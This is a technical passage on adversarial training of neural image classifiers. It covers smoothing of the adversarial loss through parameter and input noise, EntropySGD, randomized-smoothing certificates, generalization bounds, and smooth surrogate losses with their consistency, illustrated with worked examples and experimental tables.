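The later method comes from *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2023), in which Kornowski and Shamir disprove a conjecture that d^(3/2) was the best possible dependence on the number of parameters. The last row is the relevant one for adversarial training, which has access to gradients. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves that no gradient-based method can improve on the order in that row in general, and that noise in the gradients doesn't worsen it.

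The result in the last row requires randomness. *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (2026) notes that the number of queries deterministic methods need grows at least in proportion to d.

### Can another smoothing method avoid the √d factor?

The gradient-based methods in the table need no more steps as d grows, even though the bound on how fast the gradient of h_γ can change includes √d. The best of these methods take gradients at random nearby points, and their step counts come from analysing the average of those gradients directly, without using that bound.

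The dimension factor matters when we run an algorithm designed for smooth functions on the smoothed loss. Kornowski and Shamir prove that gradient descent on h_γ can need at least on the order of √d/ν steps to reduce the norm of the smoothed gradient to ν. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore slow down as the dimension grows, so the penalty isn't just a weakness of the usual proof.

They also consider whether a different smoothing method could do better. Lasry–Lions regularisation approximates any 1-Lipschitz function to within an error a, with a gradient whose Lipschitz constant is of order 1/a. This avoids the √d factor but requires solving a difficult non-convex problem at each point. They prove that if a method gathers information only within a distance of order a from θ and uses a number of queries polynomial in d, its gradient's Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √d/a,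 apart from logarithmic factors. The only other significant assumption is that the method treats all flat regions alike. Randomized smoothing achieves √d/a with a single query, so it is close to the best efficient method that uses no knowledge of the function's structure.

The proof uses a function shaped like a staircase, with about √d flat steps, that rises along a hidden random direction. A method that evaluates the function a short distance from the middle of a step will almost certainly find it flat, because in high dimensions the directions it chooses are nearly perpendicular to the hidden one. The gradient it computes must therefore be close to zero at the middle of every step. But the smoothed function still has to rise along the staircase, so its gradient must change quickly, growing and shrinking about √d times over a fixed distance.

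This staircase has kinks that bend downwards, where a rising section meets a flat one. The adversarial loss of a smooth model can't have such kinks, because it is weakly convex. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a better smoothing method for it, although a model with a very large L_θ could closely approximate a downward kink. ReLU networks can have these kinks, and even one with a single hidden layer can represent the staircase.

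Knowing the function's structure can also help. *Deterministic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) gives a simple smoothing procedure for ReLU networks that preserves the set of Goldstein stationary points and whose computational overhead doesn't depend on the dimension. The procedure needs access to the network's internal computations. Adversarial training has this access for the ReLU units, but it can only probe the attacker's maximum by running an attack.

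### Does the smoothed gradient generalise?

A small gradient of the training loss doesn't guarantee a small gradient of the expected loss on new data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, bound the difference without assuming even weak convexity. Their result covers general Lipschitz losses, including adversarial losses that are Lipschitz in the parameters. It also allows heavy-tailed noise, where occasional examples produce extremely large gradients. The Lipschitz constant can differ between examples, as long as the average of its p-th power is finite for some p between 1 and 2. When p is below 2, the variance of the gradients can be infinite.

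They measure stability by how much the smoothed gradients change when someone replaces one training example. Let κ_γ denote this change. For p = 2, the average length of the difference between the smoothed gradient on new data and on the training set is at most

2κ_γ + √(4L²/n + 4κ_γ²)

The researchers apply this to an algorithm that adds random noise to the parameters at each step, limits how far each step can move, and returns an average of the points visited. With suitable settings, the algorithm reaches a point that is Goldstein stationary for the loss on new data, with a tolerance of order

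n^(−(p−1)/(3p−1))

This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters d, whereas an earlier bound grew with √d. For p = 2, the tolerance is of order n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data. With heavier tails it shrinks more slowly, and for p = 1.5 it is of order n^(−1/7).

The stability proof bounds the probability that the algorithm ever draws the replaced example, and doesn't use the smoothness of h_γ. The bound is therefore useful only for short runs. For p = 2, the recommended number of steps is of order n^(3/5), or about 660 for 50,000 images, ignoring constants. That is just over 1% of one pass through the data, while robust overfitting typically appears after many passes.

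## Does adding noise during adversarial training make it more stable?

Loss smoothing becomes a practical training algorithm if each update draws a single random perturbation of the parameters. Xing and colleagues use this approach for adversarial training and perturb the inputs as well. One update goes as follows:

1. Pick a training example (x, y). Add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of θ and of x, which gives θ̃ and x̃.
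2. Attack the model with parameters θ̃, starting from x̃ and moving the input by at most ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, at θ̃ and the attacked input.
4. Subtract α times this gradient from the original θ, and discard the noise.
5. If θ has left a ball of radius r around zero, move it back to the nearest point of the ball.

Each update still needs only one attack, and the finished model uses θ without noise.

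The earlier worked example shows why noise in both the input and θ is useful. With a noisy input x̃, the loss becomes (|θx̃ − 1| + 0.5|θ|)². The kink at zero error is at θ = 1/x̃, which changes with each draw, so averaging over draws smooths it. The kink at θ = 0 doesn't depend on x̃, so only noise in θ can smooth it.

### Keeping away from kinks

Suppose the gradient jumps by J at a kink, and the noisy parameters θ̃ are at least ζ away from it. A change in the parameters can cross the kink only if it is at least ζ long, so the jump adds at most J/ζ times the distance moved to the change in the gradient. At such a point the loss behaves like a smooth one with a large but finite smoothness constant. The argument for noise is that θ̃ rarely falls within ζ of a kink if ζ is much smaller than γ, the typical length of the parameter noise.

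For linear regression under ℓ2 attacks, the chance that θ lands within ζ of zero after noise is added is at most of order (ζ/γ)^d. If θ is exactly zero before the noise and ζ = γ/10, the chance is about 8% with one parameter and less than one in 100 million with ten. Under ℓ∞ attacks, a single coordinate close to zero is enough to cause problems, so the bound rises to order dζ/γ. For a model with 10 million parameters, ζ would have to be far below γ/10,000,000 to keep this bound small.

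Noise can help even when training settles at a minimum that lies on a kink, as in the worked example. If two runs use the same noise, the kink gives them different gradients only when it falls between their noisy parameters, which is unlikely while the runs are close together. But when it does, the gradients differ by the full J, and single updates still jump back and forth across the kink.

The argument is weakest for models that fit their training data closely. Such a model has a residual near zero, and so a kink nearby, on many examples. Xing and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that inputs are Gaussian and that residuals don't cluster around zero, which holds for a linear model with noisy labels and plenty of data. For parameters in a smaller ball around zero, they rely on the spread of the residuals to keep training away from this kink, and treat the added noise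 as a disturbance. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about deep networks that memorise their training images, which is where robust overfitting occurs.

### The stability guarantee

Let p be the chance that the noisy point is too close to a kink. The step size α must be at most ζ/B, where B is a constant that depends on the model and data. For two training sets that differ in one example, the average distance between the trained parameters is then at most of order

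(√p + 1/√n) · α√T + (p + 1/n + Δε) · αT

where Δε is the attack's error. The general bound for losses with kinks is of order α√T + αT/n. Noise shrinks the √T term if p is small, but adds a new term, pαT, that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

With n = 50,000, T = 100,000 and an exact attack, and ignoring constants, the general bound is about 318α. The new bound is about 113α for p = 0.001, but about 1,035α for p = 0.01, which is worse than the general bound. A smaller ζ reduces p but also reduces the largest permitted step size α. In the worked example, with θ at the kink and uniform noise of radius 0.1, getting p down to 0.001 requires ζ = 0.0001, and the jump of 2 then limits α to about 0.00005. Gradient descent on the smoothed loss itself would be stable near its minimum for steps up to about 0.17.

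The theorem covers linear regression with the squared loss, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss. The ordinary hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), has its own kink, so the researchers smooth it first. Under ℓ2 attacks, this leaves a kink only at θ = 0, as with the logistic loss.

A separate theorem covers two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, in the lazy regime, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. It assumes that only the hidden layer is trained, that the labels come from a linear function plus noise, and that the step sizes add up to only log log n, or about 2.4 for 50,000 examples. The bound has the same form as the one above but applies to the difference in loss instead of the distance between parameters.

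These guarantees hold for typical random datasets, whereas the lower bound for training without noise applies to a specially constructed problem. Comparing the two therefore doesn't prove that noise improves stability on any single problem.

Noise also affects how low the training loss can go. If D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, the lowest adversarial training loss reached during the run exceeds the minimum by at most

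D²/(2αT) + αL²/2 + a term of order (Lγ + rΔε)

on average. The first two terms are the usual ones for subgradient descent. The cost of the parameter noise is Lγ, the same order as the approximation bias of a smoothed loss, and longer training doesn't reduce it.

### A regression simulation

Xing and colleagues tested whether noise makes gradients change less abruptly. They generated 1,000 examples, each with ten Gaussian inputs and a label y = xᵀθ* + label noise, where θ* has length 1 and the label noise has a standard deviation of 2. They trained a linear model from θ = 0 for 500 epochs, with α = 0.01 and ε = 2. To estimate the gradient's Lipschitz constant, they divided the change in the gradient at each step by the distance the parameters had moved.

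| Noise per coordinate | Batch size | Mean | Standard deviation | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 178.9 | 22.3 | 323.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 175.0 | 20.7 | 247.9 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 167.7 | 19.2 | 234.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 163.1 | 34.9 | 337.1 |

With batches of 100, noise of 0.02 cut the highest values by more than a quarter but the mean by only 6%. Smaller batches brought the high values back, because gradients differ between batches even at the same parameters.

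Without noise, each step is α times as long as the previous gradient. If the gradient then reverses direction and keeps its length, the ratio is 2/α, which is 200 here. The mean of 179 is close to that, which is consistent with the model bouncing back and forth across a kink.

The expected adversarial loss has a kink at θ = 0 that training can bounce across. The slope there is at least 2ε√(2/π)·√5 − 2 ≈ 5.1 in every direction, so the minimum is at zero. The attack in this simulation is so strong that the best model ignores its input, and training begins and ends near the kink. Noise reduced the extreme ratios, but the mean suggests that the gradient still tended to reverse. The experiment measured only gradients, so it didn't test whether a smaller ratio leads to better predictions on new data.

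A second simulation examined the attack-error term in the theorem. With ε = 0.2, corrupting the exact attack raised the average generalization gap from 0.085 to 0.088 over 100 repetitions. This increase is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 0.18 between repetitions.

### Weight noise on CIFAR-10

For deep networks, Xing and colleagues changed both kinds of noise. They made the parameter noise in each layer proportional to the spread of that layer's weights, with a trainable scale that started at 0.1. They replaced Gaussian input noise with random crops and flips of the images. They trained a wide residual network for 100 epochs and repeated each run five times. They also tried TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images.

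| Training | Weight noise | Crops and flips | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | No | No | 97.2% | 55.5% | 41.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | No | Yes | 72.5% | 52.7% | 19.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | Yes | Yes | 69.3% | 54.7% | 14.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | No | No | 75.5% | 37.1% | 38.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | No | Yes | 50.5% | 36.2% | 14.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | Yes | Yes | 47.9% | 37.6% | 10.3 |
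| TRADES, ℓ2 | No | No | 91.4% | 51.6% | 39.9 |
| TRADES, ℓ2 | No | Yes | 67.6% | 57.0% | 10.6 |
| TRADES, ℓ2 | Yes | Yes | 65.9% | 61.5% | 4.4 |

Crops and flips account for most of the reduction in the gap, but they are a poor test of the theory because a mirrored image is a new training example rather than a slight disturbance of the original. Weight noise narrowed the gap by a further four to six points.

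In adversarial training, the gap narrowed mainly because the networks did worse on the training set. Under ℓ2 attacks, the network trained with neither weight noise nor augmentation had the largest gap but also the highest robust test accuracy, 55.5%. The researchers say they aimed to reduce the gap without sacrificing test accuracy, and they report no significant change in test accuracy for adversarial training. Weight noise helped TRADES more, raising its test accuracy by 4.5 points. The researchers did not track the kinks in any of these runs, so weight noise may have worked as an ordinary regulariser that makes images harder to memorise.

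### EntropySGD

Gaussian noise is as likely to move the parameters uphill as downhill. EntropySGD, an optimiser that Kanai and colleagues apply to adversarial training, gives more weight to nearby parameters with a low loss. It minimises

−log ∫ exp(−Rₛ(θ′) − (k/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²) dθ′

where Rₛ is the average adversarial loss on the training set and a larger k concentrates the average closer to θ. Treat the expression inside the integral as an unnormalised probability density for θ′, with mean θ̄ and covariance matrix Σ. The gradient of the new loss is k(θ − θ̄), so each update moves θ towards the average of its low-loss neighbours.

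The new loss has the matrix of second derivatives kI − k²Σ, where Σ is a covariance matrix. Kanai and colleagues prove that Σ is finite if Rₛ is never negative, and conclude that the new loss is smooth on any bounded region even where Rₛ has kinks. Because Σ has no negative eigenvalues, the new loss can't curve upwards by more than k in any direction. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas the one for uniform noise contains √d.

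Computing θ̄ exactly is impossible for a network, so EntropySGD estimates it by Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to gradient steps. An inner loop starts with θ′ equal to θ and runs for 20 or 30 steps. In each step, the optimiser attacks a new batch with PGD, updates θ′ to lower the loss on that batch, pulls θ′ back slightly towards θ and adds noise. It keeps a running average of θ′ and moves θ towards that average after the loop. Each batch needs one attack, as in SGD, so the running time is almost the same.

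The robust test accuracies in the table are averages of three runs with ε = 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains against harmful changes to the weights as well as the inputs. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

| Dataset, network and test attack | SGD | EntropySGD | AWP with SGD | AWP with EntropySGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
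| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, AutoAttack | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, PGD | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 27.7% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

All of these runs used early stopping, a remedy that Rice and colleagues found hard to beat, so the gains are in addition to its effect. The researchers picked the stopping point using test accuracy, which may make every figure slightly optimistic. On CIFAR-10, EntropySGD had lower robust accuracy than SGD on the training set but higher robust accuracy on the test set. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than a narrower gap between training and test accuracy alone.

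The theorem may not explain that benefit. With k = 0.03, as in the experiments, the theorem's density would give each parameter a standard deviation of about 5.8 wherever the loss is flat. The noise in the inner loop was more than 10,000 times too small to sample from so wide a distribution, so the inner loop was close to ordinary SGD with a running average of the parameters. Such averaging is already known to partly reduce robust overfitting, and a comparison with plain SGD can't separate its effect from that of a smoother loss.

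### Smoothing a classifier instead of its loss

The other technique called randomized smoothing adds noise to the input when a finished model makes a prediction. In the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019, the smoothed classifier outputs the class that an ordinary classifier f predicts most often for noisy copies of the input:

F(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + u) = c

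where u is Gaussian with standard deviation σ per coordinate. A small shift in x changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the top class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no attack of Euclidean length below

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.64.

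| | Smoothing the loss | Smoothing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Noise goes into | Parameters | Inputs |
| Essential during | Training | Prediction |
| What becomes smooth | Loss as a function of θ | Class probabilities as a function of x |
| Purpose | Easier or more stable training | Certified predictions |

Smoothed classifiers are often trained on noisy inputs too, but this supplements the noise added at test time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) treats test-time noise as the key component of its defence and noisy training as a way to improve it further. SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on PGD attacks against the network's average output over noisy copies of the input.

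Smoothing a classifier doesn't necessarily remove kinks from its adversarial loss. In the worked example, averaging θ(x + u) over symmetric noise u gives the original model, θx, so the adversarial loss keeps both kinks.

### Noise limits what a model can represent

Input noise can shrink the generalization gap for a reason unrelated to kinks in the loss. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) study a simplified model of training with noisy inputs in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*. The model labels a point x by a weighted vote of the training labels, where each example's weight is proportional to the noise density at its distance from x.

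Suppose three examples lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and the middle one has a different label from the other two. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the middle example's label has weight 1 at its own location, and each neighbour's label has weight exp(−1/(2σ²)). Once σ exceeds about 0.85, the neighbours' combined weight is greater than the middle example's, and the model can no longer give the middle example its own label.

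Gao and colleagues prove that every training set has a threshold of this kind. A sufficiently flexible model can fit any labelling of the training examples below the threshold, but some labellings become impossible to fit above it. Restricting the set of possible functions makes overfitting harder, but it may also exclude the function that the task requires. The theorem applies to the voting model, not to the smoothed classifier itself, whose behaviour also depends on the unknown data distribution.

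Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs show the same trade-off. As the noise increased, training and test accuracy moved closer together, but ordinary accuracy fell. Robust accuracy also fell beyond a certain noise level. Smoothed classifiers trained without noise lost accuracy at much lower noise levels. The algorithm of Xing and colleagues uses a mild version of this training method when it adds noise to the inputs, so any reduction in the gap between training and test accuracy could partly reflect a loss of flexibility.

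### Generalization bounds for smoothed classifiers

A certificate covers one input and doesn't show how often the classifier will be right on new ones. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, combine input noise with random parameters to bound the error rate on new data under ℓ2 attacks. Their networks draw parameters from a distribution Q, and the bound compares Q with a reference distribution Q₀. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

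robust error on new data ≤ kl⁻¹(R̂, [KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n)

Here R̂ is the share of training examples that the smoothed classifier gets wrong or can't certify, and KL measures how far Q has moved from Q₀. The function kl⁻¹(a, c) gives the largest true error rate b for which a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is at most c.

Suppose R̂ = 30%, KL = 5,000, n = 50,000 and δ = 1%. The bound is then about 52%. With ten times as much data and the same KL, it would fall to about 37%. The stability bound based on η, by contrast, barely improves with more data.

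Mustafa and colleagues computed the first bounds of this kind below 100% for neural networks under attack, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds were only slightly above the error rates certified on held-out images. SmoothAdv-style training improved robustness without significantly widening the gap. Training the CIFAR-10 network, which has about 41 million parameters, and computing its certificate took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The method was sensitive to the reference distribution, Q₀. When the researchers didn't learn Q₀ from data, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than random guessing.

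They suggest that the bounds may be informative mainly because the parameters are random. Earlier bounds multiply the norms of all the weight matrices, which gives enormous values for deep networks. The new bound replaces that product with the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the parameter noise. The expected robust error under Q is an average over random parameters, so this is a form of loss smoothing. But the guarantee applies to a network that keeps its parameters random when it makes predictions, whereas the algorithm of Xing and colleagues returns a single θ.

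Random parameters can also make a model easier to attack. The damage an ℓ2 attack can do to a linear classifier is proportional to ‖θ‖, and adding random noise to θ increases this norm on average. Mustafa and colleagues prove that the expected adversarial hinge-type loss is therefore at least as high as that of a classifier fixed at the average parameters and facing a stronger attacker. They use input noise to counteract this effect. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, deterministic networks without input smoothing had higher error under PGD than the error certified for smoothed networks under any attack of the same size.

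*Distributional Adversarial Loss*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, analyses input noise through a different definition of the adversarial loss. The attacker chooses a probability distribution from an allowed family instead of a single input, and the loss is the highest expected loss over that family:

max E g(θ; z′) over all allowed distributions of z′

For a smoothed classifier, each attacked input x′ corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on x′. The work proves generalization guarantees for this loss and derives how many training examples randomized smoothing methods need. It also shows how to turn a randomized classifier into a deterministic one that is equally robust.

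The new loss still contains a maximum, so it can still have kinks. In the worked example, with Gaussian input noise of variance σ², the expected squared loss at x′ is (θx′ − 1)² + σ²θ². The σ²θ² term doesn't depend on x′, so the attacker's best choice doesn't change. The distributional loss is (|θ − 1| + 0.5|θ|)² + σ²θ², and its slope jumps by 2 at both θ = 0 and θ = 1, as it does without noise.

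## Which smooth surrogates can replace the maximum, and do they keep its minimisers?

Adding noise to the parameters or inputs keeps the attacker's maximum and averages it over the noise. A surrogate loss can instead replace the maximum, either by penalising the attacker for distance from the original input or by combining the losses at many perturbed inputs. Either change can move the minimiser. Even before any smoothing, the adversarial loss h is only a surrogate for the error rate users care about, which is how often an attack causes a wrong label.

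### Charging the attacker for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker move the input any distance but subtract a cost from the loss:

φ(θ; z) = max [g(θ; z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖²] over all z′

Here λ is the price of distance. (Envelopes use the same kind of penalty on changes to the parameters instead of the input.)

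Suppose the input gradient of g changes by at most L_zz times the distance moved, so g curves upwards by at most L_zz in any direction. The squared distance times λ curves upwards by exactly 2λ in every direction. The difference therefore has a curvature of at most L_zz − 2λ, which is negative once λ exceeds L_zz/2. The attacker then faces a dome with a single highest point and a curvature of at least 2λ − L_zz, so the earlier result for strongly concave losses shows that φ is smooth with constant

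β = L_θ + L_z·L_zθ/(2λ − L_zz)

If every constant on the right except λ equals 1, β is 2 at λ = 1, 11 at λ = 0.55, and 101 at λ = 0.505.

In the worked example with x = 1 and y = 1, the penalised loss has an exact formula as long as λ is greater than θ²:

φ(θ) = λ(θ − 1)²/(λ − θ²)

The attacker moves the input by θ(θ − 1)/(λ − θ²). With λ = 4, this is −0.03 at θ = 0.9, zero at θ = 1 and 0.04 at θ = 1.1. Under the hard limit, the perturbation jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 as θ passes 1. The penalty removes this jump, so the kink in the loss at θ = 1 becomes a smooth minimum.

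The attack takes 15 gradient steps up the penalised loss, starting from the original example. Training this way takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. For a loss that is non-convex in θ, Sinha and colleagues prove that T updates with a suitable fixed step size satisfy

average ‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ √(8βVΔ/T) + 2L_z²a/(2λ − L_zz)

where F is the expected penalised loss, Δ is how far F starts above its minimum, V is the variance of the sampled gradients, and a is the amount by which the attack misses the highest point. If the attack is exact, the gradients shrink towards zero on average. Liu and colleagues couldn't show this for h, because of its kinks.

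### Why the guarantee covers only small perturbations

At the peak of the loss minus the penalty, the two have equal slopes, and the penalty's slope is 2λ times the distance moved. The attack therefore moves the input by ‖∇g‖/(2λ), where ∇g is the input gradient at the attacked point. Since 2λ is greater than L_zz, this distance is less than ‖∇g‖/L_zz, the shortest distance over which a gradient of that size could fall to zero. The guarantee holds only for attacks that stop within that range. A smaller λ allows larger moves, but some examples may then have several peaks or none. In the worked example, once θ² exceeds λ, the loss grows faster with distance than the penalty does, and the penalised loss is infinite.

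Sinha and colleagues checked the condition on MNIST, using a network with smooth activation functions. At λ ≈ 0.37, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, but when they halved λ, the condition failed for more than 10%. The network trained with the larger λ resisted PGD better than networks trained with PGD attacks of comparable size, but it did worse than the alternatives against large perturbations, especially under ℓ∞ attacks. All the methods classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly.

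The squared ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that changes most, so it doesn't curve upwards in every direction and can't guarantee that the inner maximisation has a concave objective. The theory therefore doesn't cover the ℓ∞ attacks that most image experiments use.

It doesn't cover ReLU networks either, because their input gradients jump. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, avoid this problem by averaging the loss over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, the averaged loss has L_zz = 2M/σ² for any network, so the guarantee holds when the penalty weight on moving the input is above M/σ². But the slope of the averaged loss is at most about 0.4M/σ, so with such a weight the attack moves the input by less than 0.2σ. The noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 55σ.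 The guarantee therefore extends to ReLU networks, but again only for very small attacks.

### How the penalty changes the loss and its minimiser

An attack within the radius ε costs at most λε², so

h(θ; z) ≤ φ(θ; z) + λε²

Training on the penalised loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Sinha and colleagues extend this to new data. They let the attacker move examples by different distances, as long as the average squared distance is at most r. The worst expected loss on new data is then at most λr plus the average of φ on the training set, plus an error term of order √(d/n). With d = 10 million parameters and n = 50,000 images, √(d/n) is about 14, so the bound gives little information about a large network. They acknowledge that it may be too loose for security-critical uses.

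A low upper bound doesn't guarantee the right minimiser. In the worked example, h has its minimum at θ = 1 when ε is below 1, and at θ = 0 when ε is above 1. The penalised loss has its minimum at θ = 1 when λ is above 1, and at θ = λ when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, training would end at θ = 0.5, which minimises h only when ε = 1, where every θ from 0 to 1 is equally good. Setting λ above 1 gives the right minimiser for any ε below 1, but no positive λ does so for ε above 1.

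### Soft maxima

The hard limit on distance can stay if a soft maximum replaces the exact one. Choose N perturbed inputs z₁, …, z_N within ε of the original and compute

S(θ) = (1/τ) log [exp(τg(θ; z₁)) + … + exp(τg(θ; z_N))]

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times that term. Taking logarithms gives

max g(θ; zᵢ) ≤ S(θ) ≤ max g(θ; zᵢ) + (log N)/τ

For N = 1,000 and τ = 100, the overshoot is at most 0.07.

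The gradient of S is a weighted average of the gradients at the N inputs, with weights proportional to exp(τg(θ; zᵢ)). As two inputs trade places as the worst, the weight shifts gradually from one to the other. The speed of this shift determines the curvature. If g is L-Lipschitz in θ, S is smooth with constant at most

L_θ + τL²

A larger τ therefore makes the loss more accurate and less smooth.

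In the worked example, the worst input is always 0.5 or 1.5, so N = 2 is enough. With τ = 100, the soft maximum exceeds the true maximum by 0.007 at θ = 1, and its minimiser is at 0.995, with a curvature of about 76. Parameter noise of radius 0.01 gives the same minimiser, with a curvature of about 101. The soft maximum does slightly better here and adds no sampling noise, but using it requires knowing which inputs matter.

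That knowledge is valuable in high dimensions. If the bias is at most a, parameter noise gives a gradient with a Lipschitz constant of up to L²√d/a, while a soft maximum adds only L²(log N)/a to L_θ. With 10 million parameters and 1,000 perturbations, √d is about 3,200 and log N is about 6.9.

The advantage shrinks if the list must include every input that could be the worst. For a linear model under ℓ∞ attacks, the worst input is at a corner of the allowed box, and the box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners. The logarithm of that number is only about 2,100, so τ ≈ 30,000 would keep the overshoot near 0.07, but no computer could add up that many terms. Even 1,000 perturbations need 1,000 network evaluations per example, compared with eight gradient computations for an update with seven-step PGD.

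### Random samples miss the worst input

Drawing the N perturbations at random works poorly because random points in a high-dimensional set are almost never close to the worst one. Suppose the loss is linear in the input, with a slope of magnitude 1 in each of the 3,072 pixel values. The worst ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, for a total increase of 3,072ε. A random perturbation moves about half the pixels in the opposite direction, so its average effect is zero, with a standard deviation of 32ε. The best of 1,000 random perturbations raises the loss by about 3% of the worst-case increase. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single random perturbation reaches even half of that worst-case increase is less than one in 10¹⁶⁶.

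An ℓ2 ball has the same problem, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A random perturbation of full length typically changes a linear loss by only 1/55 of the worst-case amount.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, measured this effect on real networks. They define a family of losses that runs from the average over perturbations to the maximum:

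‖g‖_q = (E g(θ; z + δ)^q)^(1/q)

where δ is a random perturbation, for example one drawn uniformly from the allowed set. At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, high losses count for more, and the limit is the worst-case loss. The logarithm of this norm is a soft maximum of log g with τ = q, using an average in place of the sum.

For a sample of N losses, the norm lies between N^(−1/q) times the largest loss and the largest loss. With 500 samples and q = 1,000, it is within 0.7% of the largest loss. A random-sampling estimate at that q therefore nearly equals the highest loss that happened to be sampled.

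The researchers compared it with path sampling, which seeks out regions of high loss. Path sampling draws perturbations with probability proportional to g^t, raises t gradually from 0 to q, and takes the geometric mean of the losses along the way. This works because the derivative of log E[g^t] with respect to t is the average of log g under that distribution. The sampler uses gradients of the loss to move towards damaging inputs. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, the average losses were:

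| Training method | Average over perturbations | q = 1,000, random samples | q = 1,000, path sampling | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 1.22 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.76 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

For the ordinary network, 500 random perturbations gave a loss of about 1.2, while PGD reached 18. Path sampling came closer but used 500 gradient steps per image. Even at q = 1,000 the norm is well below the maximum, because it also depends on how much of the perturbation set has a high loss, so a narrow peak that determines the maximum may have little effect on the norm.

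Training on these norms gives limited protection. On MNIST, a network trained with path sampling at q = 1,000 had a loss of 1.65 under a PGD attack. The loss was 3.49 for a network trained with random samples at the same q and 0.27 for one trained with PGD. Training on CIFAR-10 was difficult because of the number of samples needed.

An intermediate loss may be the goal rather than an approximation to the maximum. Rice, Bair and colleagues argue that people probably want something between the average and the worst case. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) aim for robustness to most perturbations rather than all, and report that this takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. The distance from the maximum is then not an error, but a model trained this way may remain vulnerable to a deliberate attacker.

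### Bias and consistency

A surrogate can have the wrong value and still have the right minimiser. For example, dividing the sum in the soft maximum by N lowers the loss by exactly (log N)/τ at every θ, which leaves its gradients and minimisers unchanged. Bias in the minimiser is more serious because it leads training to different parameters, as in the worked example with λ = 0.5. At least in that example, the biases in value and minimiser both vanish as the smoothing becomes weaker, for the soft maximum and for parameter noise.

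A model's adversarial error is the probability that some allowed perturbation makes it misclassify a new example. A surrogate loss is consistent relative to a class of models if, for every data distribution, any sequence of models in the class whose expected surrogate loss approaches the lowest value possible in that class also has an adversarial error that approaches the lowest value possible in that class. The class could be linear classifiers, for example, or networks of a given design.

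If h is inconsistent, approximating it more accurately doesn't help, because even a smoothed loss with no bias would lead to the same wrong classifier.

### Convex losses can reward indecision

Consider two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a model that outputs a score f(x), and a loss ψ(yf(x)) that falls as its argument rises. The logistic loss has ψ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)). Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives the condition for the adversarial version of such a loss to be consistent relative to all possible classifiers. Some score t must satisfy

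½[ψ(t) + ψ(−t)] < ψ(0)

The left side is the expected loss of a score t when both labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss of a score of zero. A convex function can't meet this condition, because the average of its values at t and −t is never below its value at zero. Every convex loss, including the logistic loss, is therefore inconsistent for some data distributions.

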